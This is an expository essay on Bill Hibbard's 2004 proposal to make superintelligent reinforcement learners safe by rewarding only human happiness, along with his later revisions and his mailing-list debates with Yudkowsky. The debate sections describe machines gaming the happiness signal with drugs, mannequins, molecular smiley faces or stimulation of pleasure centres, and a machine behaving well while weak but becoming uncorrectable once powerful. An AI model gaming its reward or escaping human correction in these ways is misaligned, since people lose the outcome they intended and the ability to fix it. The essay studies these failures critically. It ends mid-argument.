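# Bill Hibbard's 2004 paper on advanced AI as reinforcement learning agents

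## Hibbard's starting point and the paper's account of intelligence

*Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* is a three-page paper that Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison presented at a symposium in October 2004. Most of it sketches how a mind, natural or artificial, could consist of many learning processes, each with its own reward. The final part proposes to keep machines safe once they become much more intelligent than people by rewarding their actions in the world only for making humans happy. The paper contains no formulas and reports no experiments. It is an outline that relies on other people's results in neuroscience, linguistics and machine learning, and much of it is guesswork, which Hibbard usually marks with the word "may".

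Hibbard was a visualization scientist. *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, an entry in the archive of the computer graphics society ACM SIGGRAPH, lists him as the principal author of Vis5D and VisAD, two free programs that turn weather simulations and other scientific computations into interactive graphics. His interest in AI was older. According to a 2018 profile in On Wisconsin, the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine, he had followed the field since the mid-1960s, published a book called *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, and retired in 2004 to write and speak about AI full time.

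The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held the symposium, titled Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research, in Arlington, Virginia, on October 22–24, 2004. Patrick Winston and Nicholas Cassimatis were cochairs. The symposium was small. AAAI (2004) had announced a limit of 40 to 60 participants, and the contents list in dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2004* has fourteen papers, with Hibbard's on pages 44 to 46.

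The word "integrated" mattered because by 2004 AI had split into subfields such as vision, language and planning, each with its own methods. Minsky, Singh and Sloman, in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, complained that summer that most researchers had given up on machines with common sense, and that each had instead developed a special technique that handled one class of problem well and almost everything else badly. Everyone at the symposium wanted to reunite the subfields, but they disagreed about what the combined systems should be built around. Hibbard's answer was learning from reward. On the symposium's last day, Goertzel (2004), in *Ben vs. the AI academics*, quoted and answered a message signed only "Bill", evidently from Hibbard. Its writer thought most of the systems presented were dead ends because they "made logical reasoning fundamental with learning as an add-on."

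### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner tries behaviors, receives a signal that scores their results as good or bad, and learns which ones to repeat without being shown the correct behavior.

The standard setup, as course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) lay it out, proceeds in time steps. At each step the learner receives some description of the state of its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Hibbard's name for the reward is the "reinforcement value". The learner's aim is to make the total of its rewards over time as large as possible, and in the simplest case that total is a plain sum. More often, researchers shrink the later rewards. *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning* (2018) gives the usual formula for this discounted total, counted from time t:

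Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Each R is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives 51 steps from now adds only about half a point to the total, so the learner will almost ignore it. If γ is 0.99, the same reward adds about 60. A high discount rate therefore makes the learner patient, though in finance the phrase means the reverse. The discount rate matters later to Hibbard's safety proposal because it determines whether a machine pursues quick results or works for distant ones.

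A second difficulty is that a reward may come long after the behavior that caused it. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the fatal mistake on move 12, but losing doesn't show which move was the mistake. Working out which earlier behavior caused a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. Hibbard takes the term from the 1998 edition of the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (revised in 2018). He bases his whole account of the mind on this problem.

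### Rewards in place of laws

Hibbard's safety idea came before his theory of mind. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, summarized a draft of his book for readers who had just heard the futurist Ray Kurzweil speak at a graphics conference. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought that was too optimistic and estimated about 100 years.

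Hibbard was worried about the social power of intelligent machines. His 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, starts from an estimate that a person can know about 200 other people well. He argued that intelligent machines would develop in the servers of the internet, where network economics favors a few very large systems, and that such a machine could know billions of people. It could follow in detail the social interactions that economists and political scientists only estimate with statistics, and so manipulate society in ways no human could understand.

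The best-known proposal for controlling intelligent machines comes from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, who gave robots three laws in order of priority: do not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, obey human orders, and protect your own existence. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that somebody has to judge how they apply. In the column he described the worry as a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In the 2002 paper he argued that the laws protect nobody if the machines judge their own cases, and that human judges will be overwhelmed because the cases will involve the problems of minds far more complex than theirs. He compared the laws to expert systems, programs that try to produce intelligent behavior from a fixed list of rules, and held that both fail because the world is too complicated for such a list.

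Hibbard's alternative was to design the machine's values. He reasoned that judgment is an intelligent behavior, that intelligent behavior is learned, and that learning needs values that mark results as good or bad. In people, he called these values emotions. He thought a machine whose basic value was human happiness would learn the right behavior in cases that no lawmaker foresaw, and he called this emotion love.

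Hibbard's 2001 and 2002 texts share a plan for building intelligent machines that value human happiness. Relatively simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire this learned recognition into a far more intelligent machine as its innate source of reward. That machine also learns to predict future happiness, so that it can weigh long-term results against immediate ones. Hibbard warned against using the average happiness of humanity as the reward, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. He also wanted the machine to have no values that served its own interests.

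Hibbard's design depends most on the recognizer, but he offered no evidence for that step. In the 2002 paper he said only that the learning "should not be difficult". His argument against laws also applies to a fixed recognizer. Deciding whether a face or a life counts as happy also takes judgment, and in this design a simple machine makes that judgment once, before the more intelligent one exists. If a superintelligent machine can find loopholes in a statute, it can presumably find them in a trained classifier. Eliezer Yudkowsky later attacked the 2001 passage largely for this reason, and by 2004 Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recognizer with one that keeps learning.

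### A mind made of learning processes

Unlike the earlier texts, the 2004 paper describes the machine that would receive these rewards. Hibbard first claims that reinforcement learning (RL) is essential to intelligence. He credits the argument to Eric Baum's book *What is Thought?* (2004) and illustrates it with human migration. People evolved in the tropics but learned to meet the same needs for food and warmth in the Arctic. This claim is the best supported part of the paper. Hibbard cites two studies that found known RL algorithms at work in mammal brains. Brown, Bullock and Grossberg (1999) studied the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and Seymour and colleagues (2004) studied learning in humans. But finding such an algorithm in some circuits falls far short of showing that the rest of the mind also works by reward, and Hibbard relies on Baum for that broader claim.

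The next component is the simulation model, a learned model of the world that the mind uses to predict the effects of its behavior. A creature that can trace cause and effect can get around the credit assignment problem by working out which of its past actions would have led to the reward. Hibbard includes reason and all high-level representations of sensory information in this model, and he treats language as a version of it that one brain can pass to another.

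Hibbard proposes that the brain learns such a model by reinforcement as well, with accurate prediction as the reward. Some processes only predict what the senses will report next. Prediction is a good place to start because the next sight or sound shows with little delay whether the prediction was right. Processes with harder tasks, such as finding food, can then use the model to work out which of their actions led to rewards.

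His worked example is vision. One process takes in the raw image from the eyes and the signals that move the body, and produces a three-dimensional layout of the surroundings that is "allocentric", meaning fixed to the world and not to the viewer. The process then uses this layout and the body's motion to predict the next raw image. The closer the prediction is to the image that arrives, the higher the reward.

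When a person steps sideways, a nearby chair slides across the view much faster than a distant tree. A process that represented the chair as near and the tree as far would predict this difference and get more reward than one that treated the scene as a flat picture and predicted the same shift for both. The reward therefore pushes the process toward a representation with depth, though nobody has told it that depth exists. Hibbard suggests that predicting further ahead could similarly lead to dividing the view into objects, sorting them into classes, and modeling how each class behaves. He writes that all this "may be the basis" of such learning, which is appropriately cautious because he cites no experiment for it.

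The paper then generalizes to a brain design made up of interacting processes, each with inputs, an internal representation, outputs and a reinforcement value. Inputs come from the senses or other processes, and outputs go to the muscles or other processes. For example, a process that predicts the next second can provide input to one that predicts the next hour. What one process learns to represent can also become part of another's reward, and the safety proposal directly uses this kind of link.

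The following year Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, restated the scheme as a list of five parts, which is clearer than the original. The vision process fits it like this:

| Part of a process, 2005 list | In the 2004 vision example |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement value (reward) | Accuracy in predicting the next raw image |
| Inputs from the world and from other processes | Raw image, signals that move the body, probably also results from other vision processes |
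| Outputs to the world and to other processes | Three-dimensional layout of the surroundings |
| Learning algorithm, including a simulation model | The mapping from image to layout, which the process improves as it learns |
| Discount rate for future rewards | Not given |

In 2004, Hibbard mentions the weighting of short-term against long-term results only when discussing safety. The main addition in the 2005 version is that every process has its own discount rate. He supports this by pointing to the human brain, where the limbic system responds to immediate threats and rewards while the prefrontal cortex considers long-term consequences.

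In the 2002 paper *Emotions Versus Laws*, a machine improves its predictions only because better predictions help it make people happy. Hibbard calls such derived interests safe because they serve human happiness. The 2004 design rewards accuracy in its own right, and some processes work only toward accuracy, so human happiness is no longer the machine's only value. This change makes the architecture more plausible, since a machine must understand a fair amount about the world before it can please anybody.

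### Where the other branches of AI come in

A mind that learned everything from scratch would learn far too slowly. Hibbard adopts Baum's view that most of this learning happened in advance, as evolution equipped human brains with prior biases over an immense number of generations. These biases are assumptions about the world that reduce what each brain has to learn. Hibbard equates them with prior distributions in Bayesian statistics, which give the probability a learner assigns to each possibility before seeing any data.

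An artificial mind has no such ancestry, so its biases would come from the subfields of AI, which is the idea behind the paper's title. Vision researchers know a lot about how images relate to solid scenes, and engineers could use that knowledge to constrain the mapping from image to layout in the example above, so that the process searches only among sensible mappings. Vision research would probably also show which other vision processes this one needs input from. Every specialty would still contribute its results, but as a head start for a learner instead of as a finished system.

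Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and his colleagues had asked for something close to Hibbard's design. Minsky criticized the "baby machine", a system meant to grow competent from very little initial structure, because all such attempts had made little progress. Hibbard says his design resembles Minsky's idea of the brain as a society of agents, each with a different way to think. But Minsky's architecture includes "critic" agents that detect when one way of thinking has failed and suggest another, using large stores of knowledge about which method suits which problem. Hibbard's design gives each process a reward, and learning is supposed to produce the remaining abilities.

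Hibbard says language is the hard case. Some linguists hold that children could not learn to speak as fast as they do without an inborn universal grammar, and he cites the linguist Ray Jackendoff for the idea that such a grammar could serve as the bias. But language represents most of the simulation model, so the processes that handle it must connect to details in nearly all the other processes. He links this to the symbol grounding problem, which is how to tie words to the things they stand for. Language also lets one brain take over parts of another's model without repeating the experience, so the reward for learning it must come mostly from other people, the "teacher" brains. Hibbard returns to this point in his safety proposal, which requires a machine that can learn to talk with no reward except human happiness.

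Hibbard also fits planning, the third subfield, into his account. A chess player's plan includes expectations about what each move should lead to. When the plan fails, the player can use those expectations to work out which step was to blame, so planning helps with credit assignment. With practice, successful plans become fast, unconscious responses that later plans can use as single moves. The 2005 paper adds a reason for dividing the work between planning and learned responses. Chess programs of the time mostly searched a tree of possible futures for each move, but many threats in the world require a response before such a search could finish. Hibbard argues that this favors quick learned reactions even where slow planning would be more accurate.

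### Consciousness and fast memory

Hibbard's boldest claim in the paper is that consciousness evolved to solve the credit assignment problem. He holds that it evolved as the brain's ability to process experiences that are not currently happening, whether remembered, imagined or a mixture of the two.

Hibbard's 2002 paper gives the reasoning more fully. Brown, Bullock and Grossberg had identified a mechanism in animal brains that links a stimulus to a later reward, but it works only when the delay is short and predictable. Delays in life are often long and irregular, but in a few seconds a person can mentally simulate a quarrel and its consequences a month later. This brings cause and effect close enough together for the mechanism to connect them. Hibbard conjectures, introducing the claim with "I think", that consciousness exists to supply the mechanism with these simulations. There is evidence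 for the mechanism, but the only support for the conjecture about consciousness is that the two would fit together well.

To support his view, Hibbard (2004) cites Francis Crick and Christof Koch, as well as Jackendoff. Crick and Koch thought that consciousness gives the brain's planning functions a summary of the state of the world, which Hibbard considers similar to his own view. Jackendoff observes that the contents of consciousness are purely sensory and surprisingly low-level. People are aware of phonemes, the individual sounds, when they hear speech, and of something like the "2.5-dimensional sketch" when they see, which records visible surfaces and their depth from the viewer but not whole solid objects. Jackendoff suggests that this is the level where the senses' own processing ends and the brain needs feedback from higher levels to resolve ambiguities, and he asks why consciousness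 should occur at that level.

Hibbard argues that a simulator of experience has to work in sensory terms, because experience is sensory, and that working at a low level leaves it the most freedom in what to simulate. He adds that resolving an ambiguity often means going over the same sight or sound several times. After the first pass, the brain is working from a memory, which is already a simulation. The argument is neat, but it explains an observation Hibbard already had, and he derives no new testable prediction from it.

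Jackendoff also observes that thinking seems to go on outside consciousness, which looks awkward for Hibbard's theory. Sentences arrive fully formed, and Hibbard cites experiments, reported by Koch, in which people were mistaken about whether they or someone else had made a decision. He accepts all this and writes that consciousness "does not make decisions or solve puzzles, but merely observes." This is compatible with his claim that consciousness solves the credit assignment problem only if consciousness supplies the simulated experiences and unconscious processes learn from them. He does not spell this out, but it seems to be what he means, since he assigns language, analogy and puzzle-solving to unconscious processes that learn by reinforcement, perhaps as large numbers of separate cases.

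Hibbard places a different kind of learning, fast memorization, at the conscious level itself. A person can remember an event after living through it once, whereas learning by reward usually takes many trials. Citing work by Carpenter and Grossberg and by Anders Sandberg, he attributes fast memorization to stable patterns of neural firing that form quickly and that the brain can return to later. The same mechanism stores sequences of sensations and some unconscious representations. A complete design would therefore need memorization as well as reinforcement learning. This also fits the theory, since a simulator that replays the past needs a record of it, although the paper does not draw this connection.

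When Hibbard wrote the paper, machines using reinforcement learning had matched people in narrow problem areas but fallen far short in general ones. He suggests that the missing element may have been the right configuration of learning and remembering processes, and he adds Baum's suggestion that the prior biases were also key. He does not claim that the parts he lists would produce a working mind. He does not specify the right configuration, the number of processes or a learning algorithm, and he describes only the vision process in enough detail for anyone to start building it.

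## The safety design: rewarding machines only for human happiness

The last part of the 2004 paper, four paragraphs headed "Human Safety", is about how to choose the reward. Hibbard assumes that brains are the ultimate source of power in the world, so artificial brains far more intelligent than people are a potential threat. He proposes controlling the values that reinforce a machine's external behavior, meaning what it does in the world rather than its internal predicting and modeling. The machine gets a positive reward for behavior that makes people happy and a negative one for behavior that makes them unhappy. Hibbard makes this more specific with five rules. He is firm about three and tentative about the other two, which concern unhappiness and death.

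### Everyone's happiness and nothing else

The reward covers the happiness of all humans, not only of the people who own or use the machine. The 2004 paper gives no separate argument for this, but the fear behind it is clear from Hibbard's expectation that, if nobody stops them, companies will build machines to pursue profit and governments will build them to pursue political or military power. A machine rewarded only for the happiness of its owner's customers would lose no reward by harming everyone else.

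Human happiness must also be the only value that reinforces external behavior. This keeps the machine from acquiring interests that compete with people's. In the 2001 column, Hibbard called such interests very dangerous because people could not follow the machine's thoughts well enough to sort out the effects of a conflict. The processes that build the simulation model are still rewarded for accurate prediction, but that reward may shape only internal behavior. Otherwise, a process that was rewarded for accuracy and also controlled the eyes could earn high reward by staring at a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

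Hibbard argues that the happiness of human teachers should be enough to reinforce social skills such as language, while the internal model is trained for accuracy. He is answering the worry that a machine with so narrow a reward would never learn much, because it lacks the self-interest that partly drives children to learn to talk. A teacher is pleased when the machine's answer makes sense and annoyed when it doesn't, so the machine is rewarded for speaking well. In the 2002 paper Hibbard had predicted that such machines would be "good students". He added that their teachers must be sane people of good will, since the machines would also have to learn to balance one person's interests against another's.

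Hibbard calls all this only "plausible", which seems right. What pleases people is not always true, and a machine rewarded only for their happiness may learn to flatter them. The design's best defense is probably the weight it gives to the long term, since flattery tends to make people worse off eventually, but Hibbard does not discuss the problem.

### The arithmetic of the reward

The other three rules are easier to follow with a formula. The 2004 paper contains none, so the one below is a reconstruction. It fits the summary that Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, gave of his own approach: recognize happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's values by "some formula", and weight the future heavily. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization.)

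R = w(h₁) + w(h₂) + … + w(h_N)

Here h₁ to h_N are the happiness scores of the N people counted, positive for happy and negative for unhappy. The function w leaves positive scores unchanged and multiplies negative ones by some number greater than 1. Dead people get the lowest score on the scale. R is the reward for one year. The machine tries to maximize the discounted total of these yearly rewards, with no discount on the present year. All the numbers that follow are invented.

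Hibbard wanted machines to give heavy weight to long-term happiness so that they would not provide immediate pleasure that led to later unhappiness. For example, an addictive entertainment might bring a reward of +10 now and −2 in each of the next ten years, while another behavior would bring −1 now and +1 in each of those years.

| Discounted total | Discount rate 0.5 | Discount rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
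| Behavior A | 8.0 | −5.2 |
| Behavior B | 0.0 | 6.6 |

At a discount rate of 0.5, the ten later years together count about as much as the present one, so A scores much higher than B. At 0.95 they count 7.6 times as much, and B scores higher. The preference changes from A to B at a rate just above 0.8.

Hibbard expected that giving future happiness heavy weight would have a second benefit, because the machine would have to use its simulation model to work out which conditions make people happy in the long run. But he never specifies how much weight the future should get. Even with a discount factor of 0.95 per year, a harm a hundred years away counts for only about 0.6 percent of the same harm today. A higher factor gives distant harms more weight, but it also makes the machine's choices depend more on its predictions about the distant future.

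His next rule gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that the machine helps unhappy people before it makes contented people happier. If unhappiness counts three times as much, for example, raising someone from −2 to −1 adds 3 to the total, while raising someone from +1 to +2 adds 1.

The same weighting strengthens the machine's incentive to let unhappy people die. A person at −2 contributes −6, so if that person dies and drops out of the count, the total rises by 6, compared with 2 without the extra weight. Hibbard proposes keeping people in the count after death at the most unhappy value. If the scale ends at −10, a dead person contributes −30, so the death lowers the total by 24 and the machine does better by helping the person.

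The rule on death works as intended so far, but it has some odd effects in a world where everyone dies. A death that no behavior could have prevented lowers every option's total equally, so it does not influence the machine's choices. But the machine can influence when people die. Keeping a person at +5 alive for another year is worth 35 points in that year, whereas raising a living person from −2 to +5 is worth 11. A machine with these numbers would put most of its effort into postponing deaths. It would also keep alive someone who was in agony at −9 and wanted to die, because −27 is better than −30.

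The results for births are even stranger. A child who would live for 80 years at +5 and then count as dead forever adds about 88 to the total at a discount rate of 0.95. At 0.99, the same child subtracts more than 1,000, because the machine gives so much weight to the centuries after the child's death. The rule about the long term therefore conflicts with the rule about death, since giving more weight to the future gives the machine a stronger reason to prevent births.

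In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) asked for a way of combining people's happiness, "such as by averaging", that would give a machine no motive simply to change the number of people. But averaging gives the machine a reason to want more births once most of the people in the average are dead, because each newborn then raises the average for as long as he or she lives.

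Hibbard probably had in mind a world where most deaths are avoidable. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) expected people to master the technology for living indefinitely during this century. In such a world, a machine that always treats death as "an event to avoid" is close to what he wanted. He kept the rule in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), which scores people from 0 to 1 and puts the dead at 0, because leaving them out could lead the machine to cause the deaths of people with low scores. The book does fix the problem with births, though. Its machine judges each possible future by the people who exist now, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

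### The two-layer design

All five rules assume that the machine can recognize humans and tell whether they are happy. Hibbard notes that supervised learning, which trains a system on examples that people have labeled, could produce fixed versions of both abilities, as in his 2001 plan. But the world keeps changing, especially once it contains intelligent machines, so he thought it safer for the machine to keep learning them. He proposes two sets of learning processes, which Yudkowsky later called a "two-layer system". Hibbard specifies the rewards and the link between the layers, and the inputs in the table are inferred from what each layer has to do.

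| | Recognition layer | Behavior layer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | What people look like, do and say, including their judgments of who is human and who is happy | The state of the world, from the senses and the simulation model |
| Earns reward for | Agreement from the people it currently recognizes as human | Human happiness, by the recognition layer's criteria |
| Produces | Criteria for "human" and "happy" | Actions in the world |

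The recognition layer's output becomes part of the behavior layer's reward. For example, a woman might replace her damaged face with a prosthetic one that expresses pleasure in a new way. A recognizer trained on natural faces and then frozen would miss her happiness, so the machine would earn no reward for making her happy. In the two-layer design, the people around her can see that she is happy and disagree with the machine. The recognition layer loses reward until it learns the new expression, after which the behavior layer earns reward for making her happy. Hibbard compares this to how people respond to one another's expressions and constantly relearn how to read them.

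Hibbard dropped hard-wired recognition because of this kind of change. In the June 2006 email he was still unsure that a hard-wired machine would be unfriendly, since it might understand that people would be happier if they could take on other physical forms and still count as human, and rebuild itself accordingly. But he reasoned that if the design's safety depended on the machine making that repair, the designers might as well build in continued learning from the start.

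Later in the same exchange, Hibbard (2006) explained that "agreement" means the machine should classify within the range of general human consensus. No machine could match every person's judgment in ambiguous cases, but the machine would match the consensus where one exists.

The definition's weak point is that it is circular. The recognition layer is trained by the agreement of the people it already recognizes, so it needs an initial list of humans, and the 2004 paper does not say where that list comes from. An error in the list could also persist. If the layer wrongly left out a group, its members would have no say in whether they belonged, and only the people still on the list could put them back. Hibbard kept this circularity in the 2014 book, where the people counted at one step decide by consensus who is counted at the next. He intended this to let a society admit new kinds of beings,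 but it also lets a society expel some of its members.

### Life satisfaction, the worst off and the limit on computing

In the 2004 paper, "happiness" is whatever happiness people express. In the 2005 paper, Hibbard narrows it to long-term life satisfaction, as opposed to immediate pleasure. He cites the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people who strive for pleasure fail to find happiness, while those with a purpose beyond their own pleasure do find it. Under Hibbard's theory of mind, the pleasure-seekers fail because they weight the short term too heavily and have a poor model of what will make them happy. A machine with a good model and a discount rate that gives enough weight to the future should avoid both mistakes. Hibbard considered a complex formula for well-being but preferred to let people express their own, because that best respects human freedom.

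In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, a member of one of the mailing lists, objected that a machine could find the brain's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that most people would not recognize this as life satisfaction. They see it in someone who is active, loves and is loved, does meaningful work and has good conversations, and he said the machine would learn to see it the same way. Powell answered that the machine still had only one value and that no patch would make one value enough. Hibbard said he was open to the possibility that such a machine might need other motives. His argument about life satisfaction also depends on the people whose judgment the machine learns from staying as they are, and in 2012 he admitted that a machine with this kind of reward might alter them.

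The 2005 paper also changes how the reward weighs one person's happiness against another's. Hibbard drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it, would want to make the worst-off members as well off as possible. Hibbard thought humanity was in a similar position, because nobody can predict conditions after machines begin to design ever more intelligent machines. He concluded that machines should try to maximize the happiness of the least happy people, and he hoped this would prevent a majority from using the machines to oppress a minority.

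Rawls's principle is a much stronger rule than giving extra weight to unhappiness. Suppose nine people are at +5 and one is at −2, and the machine can raise either each of the nine or the unhappy person by one point. With a threefold weight on unhappiness, helping the nine adds 9 to the total and helping the unhappy person adds 3, so the machine helps the nine. Under Rawls's principle it helps the unhappy person, even if there are nine million happy people instead of nine.

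One person whom nobody can help could therefore take up all of the machine's effort. Hibbard wrote that people who are inconsolably unhappy, through physical or mental illness, could distort the principle until machines failed to serve anybody else. His only remedy was the hope that a superintelligence could console everyone. The rule on death causes the same problem with much more certainty, because the first person to die stays at the bottom of the scale permanently, and nothing the machine does afterward can raise the minimum.

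In the 2008 paper, Hibbard returned to giving unhappiness extra weight. In his 2014 book, he explains the difficulty with the dead and settles on a compromise, an average in which each further gain in a person's score counts for less than the one before. With the curve log₂(1 + x), for example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.126 to that person's contribution, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.078. This puts the worst off first but no longer lets them block everything else. Hibbard compares the effect to progressive taxation.

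Another 2005 addition concerns the reward for accurate prediction. More computing power improves predictions, so a machine rewarded for accuracy might take resources that people need. Hibbard therefore allows the machine to expand its computers only when its simulation model predicts that the gain in accuracy will produce a net increase in human happiness. Because acquiring computers is external behavior, this in effect restores the 2004 rule that only human happiness may reinforce such behavior. However, the check relies on the machine's own forecasts and is used when there is the most reason to think those forecasts need improving.

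By 2008 Hibbard was applying the design to people as well. He thought the social contract, the laws, morals and conventions by which people live together, rests on assumptions that technology would soon overturn: that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, share the same basic motives and live for a limited time. Someone who could buy a vastly better brain and live indefinitely might end up owning the world. Hibbard proposed that, as a condition of having much more than normal human intelligence, any mind must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. Machines would have this value from the start, and people who enhanced their brains would have to adopt it. The design now covered all intelligent minds and not only humans, which greatly widened the question of whose satisfaction counts.

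### Who chooses the values

After laying out his rules, Hibbard writes that the details of the reward are "really political issues" that an educated and involved public should settle. He had argued this at greater length in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), where he rejected the idea that well-meaning researchers would take care of safety. He argued that the most powerful machines would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the wealthy organizations that owned them would choose the machines' values. In 2008 he gave the example of mining companies whose distant operations poison local people and would horrify the companies' own stockholders if they saw them up close. He argued that human institutions had coped with callous people before, but never with an agent that combined superintelligence with a complete lack of compassion.

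Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard (2003) drafted one in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. It covered any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second, with 10¹⁵ as a guess for N, and required "human happiness" as the machine's only initial reinforcement value. Exemptions could be requested for harmless applications.

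The strict version of Hibbard's enforcement plan gave the government a monopoly on such machines, modeled on the Manhattan Project, and required powerful chips to stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate. A milder version licensed private projects and placed inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation and listed events that would make the plan fail, such as a program reaching human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the threshold computing power.

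The draft also shows the risk of writing a design into law. It defined happiness using the same hard-wired recognizer, an algorithm that human behavior experts would train on faces, voices and body language. Seventeen months later, Hibbard presented the paper that replaced this design.

Yudkowsky objected that democracy gives only an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard (2003) answered that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the SIAI. This is a reasonable argument about who should hold power, but it does not address the technical point, since a legislature can mandate a faulty reward as easily as a company can build one.

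Hibbard's later writing adds another difficulty, because he wanted democratic politics, in which majorities usually win, to choose a reward that protects minorities from the majority. The 2005 paper relies on public education and a broad popular movement to produce the right choice, and on international treaties and public research money to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones. Hibbard acknowledged that none of this would help if machine intelligence grew so fast that its owners controlled the world before the public could agree on a policy. He took some comfort in thinking that a superintelligence would need long experience of the human world to build its simulation model, and that such a project would be hard to hide.

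## Yudkowsky's criticism and Hibbard's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the SIAI, argued with Hibbard on public mailing lists in 2003 and again in 2006. He made largely the same objection both times, that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness would find an easier way to produce those signs than making people happy. Hibbard changed his design between the two exchanges, and much of the second is about whether the change made any difference.

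### Drugs and mannequins, 2003

The first exchange began with a regulation Hibbard drafted on May 29, 2003, which defined human happiness using an algorithm trained on faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a euphoria drug would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins." He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. Tests on a weak machine would therefore miss the fault.

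Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a tight loop from stimulus to response, which had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind would build a simulation model that equated happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth, milk and smiles and grows into something much richer. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, yet his own model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

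Hibbard's reply explains how a machine would learn what causes its reward, but Yudkowsky was asking what the reward is. A simulation model good enough to predict that friendship makes people smile could also predict that a mannequin sets off the recognizer. Hibbard rejects the doll because he values his wife and not only the sound of her voice, whereas the drafted regulation gave the machine no initial value except the recognizer's output.

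In his better reply, Hibbard pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument works against any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one tied to things that a machine can observe. The SIAI's guidelines left their central goal ungrounded, and Hibbard thought this let designers interpret it however they liked. That is a fair complaint about the guidelines, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies to Hibbard's own grounded reward. Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

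### The smiley-face objection, 2006

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on two chapters he was writing for a book on global catastrophes. In one, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) used Hibbard's 2001 column as his example of "technical failure", in which a program runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its author expected.

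The chapter illustrates this with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of tanks hidden among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It then classifies another 100 photos correctly, but the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, and according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, it probably never happened. His argument doesn't depend on the story, because more than one rule can fit the same photos.

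Yudkowsky then asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as smiling. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by this network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it can build things at the molecular scale, it has an easier way to earn reward, and by then nobody can correct it.

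On June 5 Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human being, and that smiley faces would not fool it. He also pointed out that he had replaced the hard-wired recognizer in 2004. He asked Yudkowsky to criticize the newer paper instead, and pasted its passage on the two layers into the email.

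Yudkowsky answered the next day, in a message that Hibbard later posted with the rest of the exchange. He said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal, while most others had voiced theirs only in conversation or on email lists. He insisted that the fault was general, and that even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photos, would have learned the weather too. He also argued that the machine would not notice that its code differed from what its makers meant and hand it back, because the code is the machine. He saw "no relevant difference" between the 2001 and 2004 proposals.

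Hibbard then asked Yudkowsky to choose between claiming that RL fails to produce intelligence and claiming that it produces an intelligent machine that is unfriendly. Hibbard thought the smiley example mixed the two, since it assumed a machine that was intelligent enough to rule the galaxy but could not recognize a face. He said that if Yudkowsky had to rely on an example, it should at least address a strong version of the design, and he listed six conditions for one. In this version, the machine recognizes humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change. It follows the rules on death, on the number of people and on the extra weight of unhappiness. It also models what makes each person happy in the long run and how people's interactions affect their happiness.

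### Telling things apart and classifying them

On June 12, in another message from Hibbard's collection, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human face. He noted that a trivial program could too, because two different images are different strings of digits. But he argued that the machine also has to sort images into "plus" and "minus" the way its designers would, and that nothing in an image shows which group it belongs to.

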